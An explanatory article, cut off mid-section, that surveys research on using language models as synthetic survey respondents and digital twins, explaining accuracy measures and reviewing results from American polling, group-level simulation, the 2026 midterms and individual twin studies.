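# How faithfully language models simulate people from other eras and cultures

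## What would count as a faithful simulation of a person?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. In the past few years, social scientists have begun to use these models as stand-ins for people. They describe someone to the model, such as a retired bus driver in Ohio or a Bulgarian pensioner, ask it a survey question, and treat the reply as an estimate of what that person would have said. Historians have tried the same with people who died long before anyone could poll them. Researchers are drawn to the method mostly because interviews are expensive and fewer people agree to them than used to. Some companies already use models in place of public opinion polls. The Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, refuses to, and Courtney Kennedy, who heads its work on methods, gives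 both ethical and scientific reasons.

Whether simulating people with a language model works depends a good deal on the purpose. A set of simulated answers can match a country's average to within a point even if none of the simulated respondents resembles a citizen of that country.

### How a model produces an answer

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust a model on a very large body of text until it predicts the next word well. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The model computes a probability for every possible next word, given the words so far. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a text that begins "Can you come", where "home" is a likely next word and "bananas" is not. Changing "come" to "eat" reverses that. To write a longer text, software picks one of the likely words at random,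 weighted by probability, adds it to the end and repeats the step.

A base model is one that has had only pretraining. Given a survey question, it continues the text, perhaps with an answer and perhaps with another question. Nearly all public chatbots have also had tuning, which is later training that makes a base model follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer, or that a reward model (a second model that scores answers in the raters' place) scores highly. Tuning makes a model much easier to use as a respondent, but it can also change the model's answers, because raters may prefer replies that a given population would not give.

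Researchers specify the person with a persona prompt, an instruction that describes someone and asks the model either to answer as that person or to predict that person's answer. The prompt only changes the probabilities of the model's possible answers. Suppose that for some persona the permitted answers to a question, numbered 1 to 5, get 5, 20, 50, 20 and 5 per cent. A researcher can record those percentages, if the system exposes them, draw one answer at random, or take the most probable answer. A researcher who always takes the most probable answer will collect a hundred 3s from a hundred such personas, even though the model gave the other four answers half of the probability.

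### Where silicon sampling came from

The method owes its name to Argyle and colleagues, political and computer scientists at Brigham Young University. They worked with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which is now several generations out of date, so their results are history and no guide to current models. They started from an obvious objection: the people who write the internet are not a representative sample of anyone. If $V$ is a vote and $B$ a person's background, the model's overall picture of the vote is

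$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B).$$

The second factor, how often each background appears in the training text, is badly skewed, so they replaced it with the real distribution. They took backgrounds from participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, and described each participant in a short first-person paragraph that included details such as race, gender, age, ideology, party and church attendance. GPT-3 then completed the sentence "In 2016, I voted for". Doing this for thousands of participants produces a silicon sample.

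The correction is only as accurate as the first factor, so the model must know how people of each background actually vote. This requirement relates to algorithmic fidelity, which Argyle and colleagues defined as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in real human groups. They set four criteria: readers cannot tell the generated answers from human ones; readers can work out from an answer the background given in the prompt; the answers follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content; and ideas, demographics and behaviour are related as they are in human data. They set no numerical threshold for any of the four.

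Voters simulated with GPT-3 gave Mitt Romney 39.1% of the two-party vote in 2012, compared with 40.4% among survey respondents. Donald Trump's simulated share was 43.2% in 2016, compared with 47.7% in the survey, and 47.2% in 2020, compared with 41.2%. The 2020 election took place after GPT-3's training text ended. Individual simulated voters matched their human counterparts in 85 to 89% of cases, but the prompt stated each person's party, which may have raised that figure. The match was 97% among strong partisans and 53%, about chance, among pure independents in 2020.

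In their most demanding test, they gave GPT-3 a participant's answers to eleven questions and had it supply the twelfth. They then compared associations between questions using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. The simulated values differed from the human ones by 0.026 on average. They stated that this test did not evaluate whether the simulated answers matched those of individual participants. Two years later, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, proposed guidelines for judging whether a model succeeds at a particular task, a more cautious aim than endorsing a model in general.

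### What can be right while something else is wrong

Suppose a hundred people rate a statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Fifty answer 2 and fifty answer 4. A model plays all of them and answers 3 every time. The real and simulated means are both 3, so the simulation is perfect by the usual headline measure, even though none of the people answered 3.

Aggregate accuracy is how closely simulated averages or percentages match the real ones. For one question, the error is the simulated mean minus the real mean. Errors over many questions can be combined in two ways, which can give very different results. GPT-3's errors in the three elections were −1.3, −4.5 and +6.0 percentage points. The mean bias, which is their plain average, is about 0.1 points because the misses cancel. It is useful for detecting a consistent lean. The mean absolute error, which drops the signs before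 averaging, is 3.9 points and shows how far off a typical estimate is.

Spread needs a separate measure, such as the standard deviation, which is the typical distance of answers from their mean (formally, the square root of the average squared distance). In the example it is 1 for the people and 0 for the model, so the ratio of standard deviations, simulated over real, is 0. A ratio below 1 means compressed spread. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 real Americans in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. In a November 2026 revision, the ratio was 0.70 for Claude Opus 5.5 with only demographic facts in the prompt. Even with a ratio of 1, the simulated and real answers can be distributed differently. If three quarters of the simulated answers were 3 and the rest were divided equally between 1 and 5, the standard deviation would again be 1, but the model would show a broad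 consensus with two fringes when the public is in fact evenly split. Earth mover's distance measures this difference as the average number of steps one must move the simulated answers along the scale to turn them into the real ones, which here is a full step. The literature on AI and values uses the term distributional pluralism for a model whose answers occur in the same proportions as a population's.

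A model can rank two groups correctly and still exaggerate the difference between them. For example, two groups of the public might have true means of 2.8 and 3.2, while the model puts them at 2 and 4. The order is right, and so is the overall mean if the groups are equal in size. But the gap is 2 points instead of 0.4, five times too large, and a reader of the simulated poll would conclude that the country is deeply divided. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports this kind of exaggeration from a Pew test.

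Correlation, the most popular measure in this field, does not detect that error. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, whatever their level and scale, so the two groups above would score a perfect 1. Pooling different questions can also easily inflate it. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) compared simulated and real averages for 30 countries in the European Social Survey on 42 questions. The correlation was 0.82 when all questions were pooled, but the median correlation for individual questions was 0.44. The pooled figure is higher because some questions have longer answer scales, and a model gets credit for putting answers to a ten-point question higher than answers to a four-point one.

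A faithful simulation also has to reproduce how people's attitudes combine. Suppose fifty people say yes to two questions and fifty say no to both. A simulation that draws each answer separately will get the correct 50% yes on each question, but about half of its simulated people will hold a mixture of views that no real person holds. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) measures this problem by treating each respondent's complete set of answers as a point. It finds the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one, takes the 95th percentile of those distances, and divides by the same quantity among real people. A score of 1 means that the simulated crowd is as close to the real one as a second human sample would be. On 100 questions put to Americans, six mostly small models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Drawing every answer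 independently from the real percentages, without a model, did better, at 1.16. That baseline uses the real percentages, which gives it an advantage, and some stronger models came close to it or beat it, but it is still a low standard because it ignores how answers go together.

Models can also err in the opposite direction, by making people too consistent. In Park and colleagues' study, the average correlation between pairs of survey questions was 0.12 among the real participants and 0.36 among simulations based on demographic facts. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit using a Lithuanian survey, likewise found that simulated respondents were too coherent, although the relationships between variables were in the right direction.

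Matching a single person is harder still. Individual accuracy is how well simulated answers track the differences between real people within a group. It matters most for a digital twin, a simulated respondent built from one real person's earlier answers or interview. In the earlier example of a hundred people, suppose a second model picks 2 or 4 for each person by coin toss. It gets the mean and the spread right, and it gives the exact answer about half the time, while the model that always answers 3 never does. Yet the mean absolute error per person is 1 for both, because one misses everybody by 1 and the other misses half of them by 2. Root mean squared error squares each miss before averaging, which gives large misses more weight, so the model that always answers 3 scores better, with an error of 1 against 1.41. On these measures, a model that always guesses the middle can do as well as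 or better than one that reproduces the real spread. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) found this pattern in European data on attitudes to AI, where conventional statistical models trained on the real answers predicted individual respondents best but varied far too little.

People do not always repeat their own answers, which limits how accurately a model can predict them. Normalised accuracy adjusts for this by dividing the model's accuracy by the rate at which people give the same answers when asked again later. In a subsample of 200 people, the demographic simulations of Park and colleagues matched the real person's answer 61% of the time, and the people matched their own answers 80% of the time after two weeks, so normalised accuracy was about 0.76. But a model can score well on this measure without telling any two people apart.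 If 70 people in a hundred say yes, a model that says yes for everyone is right 70% of the time, and with the same retest rate its normalised accuracy would be 0.88. It is therefore worth also reporting the correlation between simulated and real answers across people within the group.

Finally, a faithful simulation should respond to an experiment as real people do. In a typical experiment, researchers show something, such as a news story, to a random half of their participants and then compare the two halves. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) proposed repeating known experiments on a simulated sample to see whether the results replicate. The usual measure of an effect is Cohen's d, the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation. If simulated answers vary less than real ones, the same difference in means produces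 a larger d. For example, a shift of 0.2 points is a d of 0.2 when the standard deviation is 1, but a d of 0.4 when it is 0.5. When Park and colleagues gave the model interviews and survey answers, simulated effects in five experiments correlated with the real ones at 0.92 but were, at the median, 4.9 times too large. Such simulations might be good enough for guessing which of several messages works best, but anyone who used their effect sizes to decide how many participants to recruit would recruit far too few.

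D'Ecclesiis and colleagues argue that researchers should choose among these measures based on the intended use. They decline to combine the results into one score because the weights would be arbitrary. Filling in a missing answer requires individual accuracy, while a study of polarisation requires only that the spread of answers be right.

### Why other countries and other centuries are harder to check

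All of these tests need human data, some of it unusual. Published percentages are enough to check an average, but checking links between attitudes requires each person's answers, normalised accuracy requires answers from the same people on two occasions, and checking an experimental effect requires results from an experiment on people. All of this data exists in quantity, in English, for present-day Americans, so most evaluations have used them. Americans are also a prime example of what psychologists call a WEIRD population: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

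The benchmark is less certain in comparisons between countries, because a 7 out of 10 may not mean the same thing in Helsinki as in Sofia. Survey researchers have long worried about this problem, which they call measurement equivalence. A model can also misread the scale. The better of Wang's two small models ranked countries backwards on 11 of 42 questions, and on ten of those the numbers ran against the direction of the question. Putting the ends of the scale into words removed most of the reversal. Without that check, a misread scale would have looked like ignorance of the countries. Even a correct ranking doesn't show how the model reached it, which could be through survey results or through national stereotypes that happen to be right. Models also have less text to learn from for many countries. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), a comparison of simulated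 and real Singaporeans, describes the training data on Singapore as thin compared with the data on Anglo-European countries, and counts the gap between the simulated and real samples there as a first-order threat to inference.

Survey data on past opinion are limited. The General Social Survey has tracked American opinion since 1972, but many of its questions were included only once or twice, and new ones tend to be added after an issue has become prominent. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) point out that it has included a question about a right to same-sex marriage since 2008, so it doesn't show what Americans thought of it in the 1970s. They predict the answers for such missing years, which they call retrodiction, and test the method by hiding years for which answers exist and by comparing predictions with other pollsters' figures. This is a fair test, but it works only for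 periods with polling data.

There are no polls from 1880 that researchers could withhold from a model and then use to test its simulations. The surviving newspapers, books and letters were written by people who were not a representative sample of the public. Recent text also dominates pretraining, so any answer can contain anachronisms (knowledge, style or assumptions that did not exist in the period). A historical model, pretrained only on texts from before a set date, is meant to prevent this, but researchers still have no survey to compare its answers with. They can still check whether the simulated text resembles real text of the time, which is close to the first criterion of Argyle and colleagues.

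Their own study gives a reason not to rely too heavily on that criterion. They had 2,873 people judge short lists of words describing Republicans and Democrats, some written by survey respondents and some by GPT-3. The judges took GPT-3's lists for human about as often as the human lists (61.2% against 61.7%). But they guessed the writer's party correctly 59.5% of the time with the human lists and 52.2% with GPT-3's, so they could learn less from GPT-3's lists about the kind of person who was supposed to have written them.

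## How well do models reproduce the opinions of present-day Americans?

The United States is the favourable case for silicon sampling because models' training data includes decades of published American poll results and more text about Americans than about almost any other population. If the method reproduces American opinions poorly, it probably won't do better with Bulgarians or with newspaper readers of 1880.

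In an early test, Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, had ChatGPT play respondents to the American National Election Studies, the survey that Argyle and colleagues had used. ChatGPT filled in the survey's feeling thermometers, on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a group. The average synthetic opinions looked remarkably similar to the human ones, but the answers varied far less than real ones, and the relationships between people's backgrounds and their answers were often wrong. A political scientist who used the synthetic data to estimate how age affects feelings about a group, for example, could easily have reached a false conclusion. The same prompt also gave different results over a period of three months, which makes such a study hard to repeat. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but tests of 2026 models have found the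 same combination of decent averages and poor detail.

### Familiar questions and new ones

Models do best on questions that pollsters ask all the time. In an early example, *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024) drew personas at random from the demographic make-up of the election survey's sample, rather than copying real respondents one by one. A language model then chose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump for each persona, as if voting in 2020. Over ten repetitions, Biden's share averaged 57.43%, with a standard deviation of 0.46 points. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real answers (a measure of how far apart two distributions are, with 0 for identical ones) was 0.0004. For a vote this close to even, that corresponds to an error of about 1.4 percentage points. However, the result of the 2020 election had been public for more than three years by 2024, so the model may have learned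 it from its training data.

Current attitudes are a harder test. Verasight, which sells surveys of human respondents and so has a commercial interest in synthetic ones failing, has published a series of reports on synthetic surveys. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes the first. On Trump's approval rating and on the generic ballot, which asks which party people would vote for in a congressional election, the models missed the real figures by between 4 and 23 points, depending on the model. Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump and almost never answered "don't know", though about 3% of the humans did. Researchers have also shifted headline estimates by ten points or more just by reordering the facts about each respondent in the prompt.

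Verasight later did much better with a system called THESEUS. According to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, it came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and 1.8 points on the generic ballot. An ordinary poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the synthetic answers to these two questions were as close as one could reasonably expect. This is probably the best evidence for the method, and it is more convincing because the firm would rather have found the opposite.

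But on newer or lower-profile questions THESEUS was off by as much as 12.8 points, probably because pollsters publish the president's approval rating constantly, so a model has many real results to draw on, but few or none for a new question. The method's best results are therefore its least useful, since anybody can look up a real poll of Trump's approval rating for free, whereas a synthetic poll would be worth paying for on a question nobody has asked yet. *AI polls are fake polls*, an essay on Nate Silver's website, objects more generally that the main purpose of a poll is to gather new data, and a model that answers from what it has already read gathers none.

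The same essay describes two companies that try to get round this by giving their models fresh information. Aaru feeds its simulated people the news they would probably consume, and Electric Twin uses its customers' own data about the audience they want to imitate. The objection has less force against Electric Twin's approach because it starts from data about real people. In Verasight's experiments, live news did not help, and neither did newer models or combinations of several models. Some of these changes made the answers worse.

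Increasing the sample from 500 simulated people to 5,000 also made little difference, reducing the average error from 6.8 points to 6.7. In a random sample of humans, the same increase would cut the margin of error from about 4.4 points to 1.4, because much of the error in a small poll comes from chance in who gets picked. Almost all the error in the synthetic poll came from how the model represents the public, which stays the same however many responses it generates. A margin of error calculated from the number of simulated respondents, as a pollster would calculate it for real ones, is therefore close to meaningless.

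### Errors about groups

A national figure can also be right because two errors cancel. In the THESEUS tests, the overall results were off by 6.6 points, but the results were off by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The system pulled every group towards an even split, which can leave the total almost unchanged. For example, if 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans disapprove of a president, a model might put them at 76% and 22%. If the parties are equal in size, the true total is 50% and the simulated one is 49%, so checking only the total would miss errors of 14 and 12 points.

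Models tend to be least accurate for smaller groups. In Verasight's first report, the average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, and the error on disapproval of Trump reached 15 points for some key groups, such as Black respondents. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* later summarized the same results as an average subgroup error of 10 points, with errors of up to 30 points for the smallest groups. Some of the 30-point error may be noise in the human data, since a survey contains few members of a small group, but sampling noise alone would not explain it unless the group had only a dozen or so respondents. Accuracy also falls for people with less common combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use models in place of hard-to-reach people, because the models' answers are least reliable for those people.

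The Pew Research Center got a similar result when it created digital twins from profile information, gave them survey questions and compared their answers with the results of high-quality opinion polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Smith also found that they exaggerated the differences between groups and tended to portray some answers as nearly universal. If 70% of the public holds a view and the simulation shows 97%, the majority is correct but the minority shrinks from 30% to 3%, and a politician who relied on the simulation might conclude that there was no opposition worth talking to.

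Pew also has some stake in the result. It refuses to use synthetic polls, a position Deane (2026) reaffirmed in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* two days before the test came out, so a finding that they work well would have been awkward for Pew. This matters less because results in this field are usually easy to check, since anyone can put a published survey's questions to a model and count the answers.

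Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* that federal agencies increasingly use language models to analyse and simulate public opinion. They add that inaccurate estimates of particular groups' opinions can mislead the agencies' outreach, consultation and policy design.

### Worse than the survey average

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) put questions from ten high-quality American and Canadian surveys to three leading models, using personas defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Overall, the models' answers for the groups were less accurate than simply giving every group the survey's average answer. That crude baseline is a natural threshold for judging whether a simulation of a group is useful.

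The comparison matters because the survey average contains no information about how groups differ. A model can look accurate by staying near that average, since most groups are close to it. If 60% of all adults support a policy, with 56% in one group and 64% in another, an estimate of 60% for both is off by only 4 points each time. Estimates of 50% and 70% put the groups in the right order but are off by 6 points each.

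A little algebra shows what it takes to lose this contest. Let $m$ be the survey average and $m + d$ a group's true figure. Suppose the model's figure is $m + b + kd$, where $b$ is its error about the overall level and $k$ is the factor by which it stretches or shrinks the group's departure from the average. Then

$$\text{model's error} = b + (k-1)d, \qquad \text{baseline's error} = -d.$$

If the model has the overall level right ($b = 0$), it loses only when it more than doubles the real differences ($k > 2$) or reverses them ($k < 0$). A model that gets the differences right also loses if its level is off by 5 points and the groups are only 4 points from the average. Ratto's result therefore can't come from shrunken or mildly exaggerated differences alone. The models must often have had the wrong level, reversed the differences or greatly exaggerated them.

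The baseline uses the real survey average, which someone running a synthetic poll wouldn't have, so doing worse than the baseline doesn't show that the models know nothing. But people often have a published national figure and want to know how it breaks down by group. On average, they would do better to assume that the groups don't differ than to ask a model.

*Population Fidelity* (2026) uses a similar baseline and finds that much of the models' apparent accuracy reflects closeness to the centre of the survey. Its overall score combines accuracy with other measures, including whether the model reproduces the pattern of differences between groups. That measure held the score down in 159 of the combinations tested, and accuracy did in none. In another 30 combinations, the simulated pattern had essentially no relation to the real one.

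Ratto also found that the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. They rarely got right which groups differ most. On some questions about access to services and other lived experience, they erased the differences between groups. This may be the most harmful error, because a health department might run a survey to learn whether poorer people have more trouble getting care, and a simulation that gives everyone the same experience would hide the problem.

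### Too far apart or too alike?

These studies seem to disagree about the direction of the error. Pew found that models exaggerated differences between groups, while the simulated parties were too similar in THESEUS. Ratto found both errors, depending on the topic, and different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

Models may exaggerate the differences between groups partly because researchers often use only a model's most probable answer. If "yes" has a probability of 55% for one group and 45% for another, this method has everyone in the first group say "yes" and everyone in the second say "no", which turns a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap. But this can't fully explain the exaggeration. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) drew each answer at random from the model's probabilities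 and still found a gap between the parties that was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one. Its personas included party and ideology as well as age, gender, race and education, and these labels may determine the model's answers more than they determine real people's.

The same study found that correlations between answers to questions from different domains were at least 1.6 times as strong in the models' answers as in real people's, and 4.65 times as strong with GPT-6.1-Sol, a recent OpenAI model. The study compares the simulated population to one made up of ideologues, as described by the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in the 1960s that few ordinary citizens hold coherent ideologies. GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent, so its figure is not directly comparable with those for the other models. Barrie and Cerina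 (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, tested 28 models on 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey and also concluded that personas distort how beliefs fit together.

Models can exaggerate the differences between groups and still make each group too uniform. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models, now several generations old, with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. When the models spoke as members of a group, they often sounded more like outsiders imagining the group than like its actual members. They also gave a narrower range of answers than real members do. Average answers can't reveal either fault, and a simulated blind person might give a typical opinion on immigration but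 talk about blindness in a way that few blind people would.

The persona method itself causes some of the lack of variety. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared two ways of questioning GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model either played a member of a group twenty times or directly estimated what percentage of the group would choose each answer. The comparison covered 84 policy questions and 20 groups, or 1,680 cases, with real answers from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans.

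Direct estimates came closer than role-play to the group's average in 73% of cases and to the full distribution in 77%. The averages improved by 10.4% of the length of the answer scale, a large improvement. Role-play gave a standard deviation 0.42 below the human one on average, whereas direct estimates overshot by only 0.04. So the model could estimate the distribution of opinion better than its role-play of individual people suggested. The survey came out before the model's training data ended, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the data may have included summaries of the results, but this applies to both methods and doesn't explain the difference between them.

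### The 2026 elections

That worry about memory applies to most of this research, and the only sure way to remove it is to simulate answers before the real ones exist. Researchers had a chance to do this with the American midterm elections of November 2026.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 competitive races. The team adjusted a table of 21 million voter types to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification, then drew 1,000 personas per state from it. GPT-6-sol, an advanced OpenAI model, estimated how likely each persona was to vote each way. The team froze the forecasts five weeks before election day and later compared them, and polling averages from the day of the freeze, with preliminary returns.

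| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean squared) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The polls were slightly more accurate than the synthetic forecasts. Both leaned towards the Republicans. After subtracting each set's average lean, the typical (root-mean-square) error is about 6.0 points for the synthetic forecasts and 5.1 for the polls, so roughly half of the polls' advantage came from leaning less. With only 14 races, calling one more winner correctly is very weak evidence of greater accuracy.

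Verasight notes that elections are close to a best case for simulating respondents. Party loyalty settles most votes, and the personas benefited from real election results and Pew's human survey data. The synthetic respondents got the direction of most demographic divides right, with a correlation of 0.79 with the CNN Voter Poll, but understated their size. They did worst on young people, people who had not voted in 2024, and independents, the voters a campaign would most like to understand. GPT-3 also had trouble with independents.

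A second team, from Amsterdam and Oxford, simulated voters for the House of Representatives and erred in the other direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave their personas biographies, memories of notable events and, for some, exposure to news. The personas then decided in stages whether to vote and for whom. These additions moved the estimates towards the Democrats, in line with contemporary polls, but the final Democratic margin was 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Personas that used news to form their judgements favoured the Democrats more than those that saw none, although the uncertainty was substantial.

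*A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that the polls had the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage, so the simulation's error against the actual result was probably smaller than its 10-point gap from the polls suggests. Even so, one set of personas leaned towards the Republicans and another leaned heavily towards the Democrats in the same election year. Pollsters therefore can't correct a synthetic poll by subtracting a standard bias, because the bias depends on how the personas were built.

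## Can a model predict one person's answers, or the result of an experiment?

A persona that gives only age, education, race and party fits many people, so the model can't tell them apart. A digital twin is based on much more information about one real person. Researchers usually make one by putting everything the person has told them into the prompt, adding a new question, and instructing the model to answer as that person would. They use the same model for everyone and change only the prompt.

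### Building a twin

Park and colleagues built their twins from interviews. In the summer of 2024, an AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours. It followed a script about people's life stories and their views on current issues, which sociologists had written for an earlier project, and added its own follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words, and the model received each one in full. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

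The much-cited figure of 85% comes from the first version of the study, which used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The twins chose the same answer as the real person on 68.85% of the survey questions. Participants repeated their own answers on 81.25% when retested, so normalised accuracy was 0.85. In the revision of November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 received each participant's interview and their answers to other survey questions. It matched 72.8% of participants' answers against a retest rate of 79.5%, a normalised accuracy of 0.92. In the revision, twins given only interviews did as well as twins given only survey answers, whereas in the first version those given interviews did clearly better.

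In their interviews, participants stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and said something from which it could be inferred for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The model's accuracy seems to depend more on these facts than on the person's way of talking, since replacing the transcript with a bulleted summary lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Deleting a random 80% of the transcript lowered it to 67.1%, so most of the two-hour interview added little.

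Researchers can also build twins from questionnaires. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia (2025) describes a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who answered 500 questions over four rounds, taking 2.42 hours on average. The questions cover demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, and include several well-known behavioural experiments. In a first test, twins built from these data predicted answers held back from the prompt with 72% accuracy, or 88% of the accuracy of the participants' own repeated answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) cite these figures in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, but note that nobody had compared the twins with simpler personas and that the twins had reproduced only about half of the experimental effects.

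### The funhouse mirrors study

Peng and colleagues therefore invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects that ranged from luxury goods to political donations, and had each person's twin take the same studies. They registered 164 outcomes in advance, and 1,784 of the original participants took part. Their measure of accuracy gives credit for near misses:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{average distance between the twin's answer and the person's}}{\text{length of the scale}}.$$

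If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. They also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between twins and their originals across people. The main results, with GPT-4.1, were:

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
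| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers barely improved its accuracy. It raised the correlation more, but a correlation of 0.20 still means that the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.232. The correlation in the third row is above zero because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question, and the model could react to the version without knowing anything about the person.

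Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. One is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins' answers stayed too close to the model's default. On a scale from 0 to 1, they were on average 0.175 away from the model's answer when it had no information about the person, and 0.252 away from the person's own answer. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because human answers vary a good deal by chance and two answers from the same model have a lot in common. But the twins' answers also varied less than the real ones on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Another distortion is stereotyping. The full twins' answers were only 0.132 away from those of personas with the same demographic facts, so they were closer to the answers of a typical member of the demographic group than to those of the people the twins were modeled on.

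The twins also showed representation bias, in that they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Peng and colleagues call the fourth distortion ideological bias. For example, the twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they represented. The fifth is hyper-rationality. When questions had correct answers, such as those about fees and surcharges, the twins tended to answer them all correctly, unlike the people they represented.

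The weak correlations are only partly due to the language model. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model separately for each outcome, using the same personal information plus other participants' real answers to the new question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even when it was trained on answers from 650 people. The twins, which had no real answers to the new question, did as well as the conventional model did with answers from about 180 people. So even 500 of a person's answers seem to contain little information about how they will respond in an unfamiliar study, and language models seem to extract a fair share of it.

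### How a twin can be 85% accurate and correlate at 0.20

If 90% of people say yes to a question, a model that always predicts yes is 90% accurate, but its correlation with the real answers is undefined because its predictions never vary. Peng and colleagues count the correlation as zero in such cases.

The same thing happens in milder form on real surveys. In Park and colleagues' data, giving everybody the most common answer to each question is right 59.3% of the time. Dividing by the retest rate of 79.5% gives a normalised accuracy of 0.75, for a method that uses no information at all about the person. A persona with demographic facts was right 60.4% of the time, only about a point more. It is therefore more informative to put the most common answer at 0 and the participants' own consistency at 1. On that scale the demographic persona scores 0.05, and the twin with an interview and survey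 answers scores

$$\frac{72.8 - 59.3}{79.5 - 59.3} \approx 0.67.$$

This is less impressive than 0.92 but still good, and it shows that the most detailed twins pick up a lot about individuals. The high floor of the accuracy measure therefore explains only part of the conflict.

The two teams also calculated correlations differently. According to Peng and colleagues, Park and colleagues' first version correlated each participant's answers with the twin's across questions. A twin scores well on that measure if it gives high answers to the questions that get high answers from nearly everyone. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people for one outcome at a time, which is the measure a researcher needs to predict who will buy a product or vote for a candidate.

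Most of the remaining difference is probably due to the questions. Park and colleagues asked about religion, work, politics and family, which people tend to discuss when they tell their life stories, and the twins given the most information also had the person's answers to related survey questions. Peng and colleagues' twins were tested on situations that their questionnaires had hardly covered. The economic games in Park and colleagues' study support this explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' predictions of participants' choices were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everybody was off by 0.28, so the two-hour interviews made no measurable difference.

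Park and colleagues checked for most of the distortions that Peng and colleagues had reported. Their thin personas had similar faults, but giving the model both an interview and survey answers removed or reduced several of them. The twins given the most information agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with a default simulation of no particular person 64% of the time, so they were no longer closer to the default than to the person. The gaps in accuracy by education and income also shrank, but hyper-rationality did not. Three of the team have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people. This gives them a stake in the result, although they designed the study and collected the data before founding it. The team has not released the interviews, so outsiders can't fully check the most favourable findings.

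The two studies suggest that a twin can often fill in a missing answer on a subject the person has already talked about, but that it predicts the person's response to something new poorly. Synthetic polls have much the same weakness. A twin is also expensive to make. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of tests, so anyone with just one question would do better to ask the person directly.

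### Predicting the results of experiments

A researcher who tests a message about vaccines usually wants to know how much it changes people's answers on average, rather than whose answers it changes. The average change is easier to predict. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the text shown to participants in one condition, and the question that followed. They repeated this for many hypothetical people in each condition, then took the difference between the average simulated answers in two conditions as the predicted effect.

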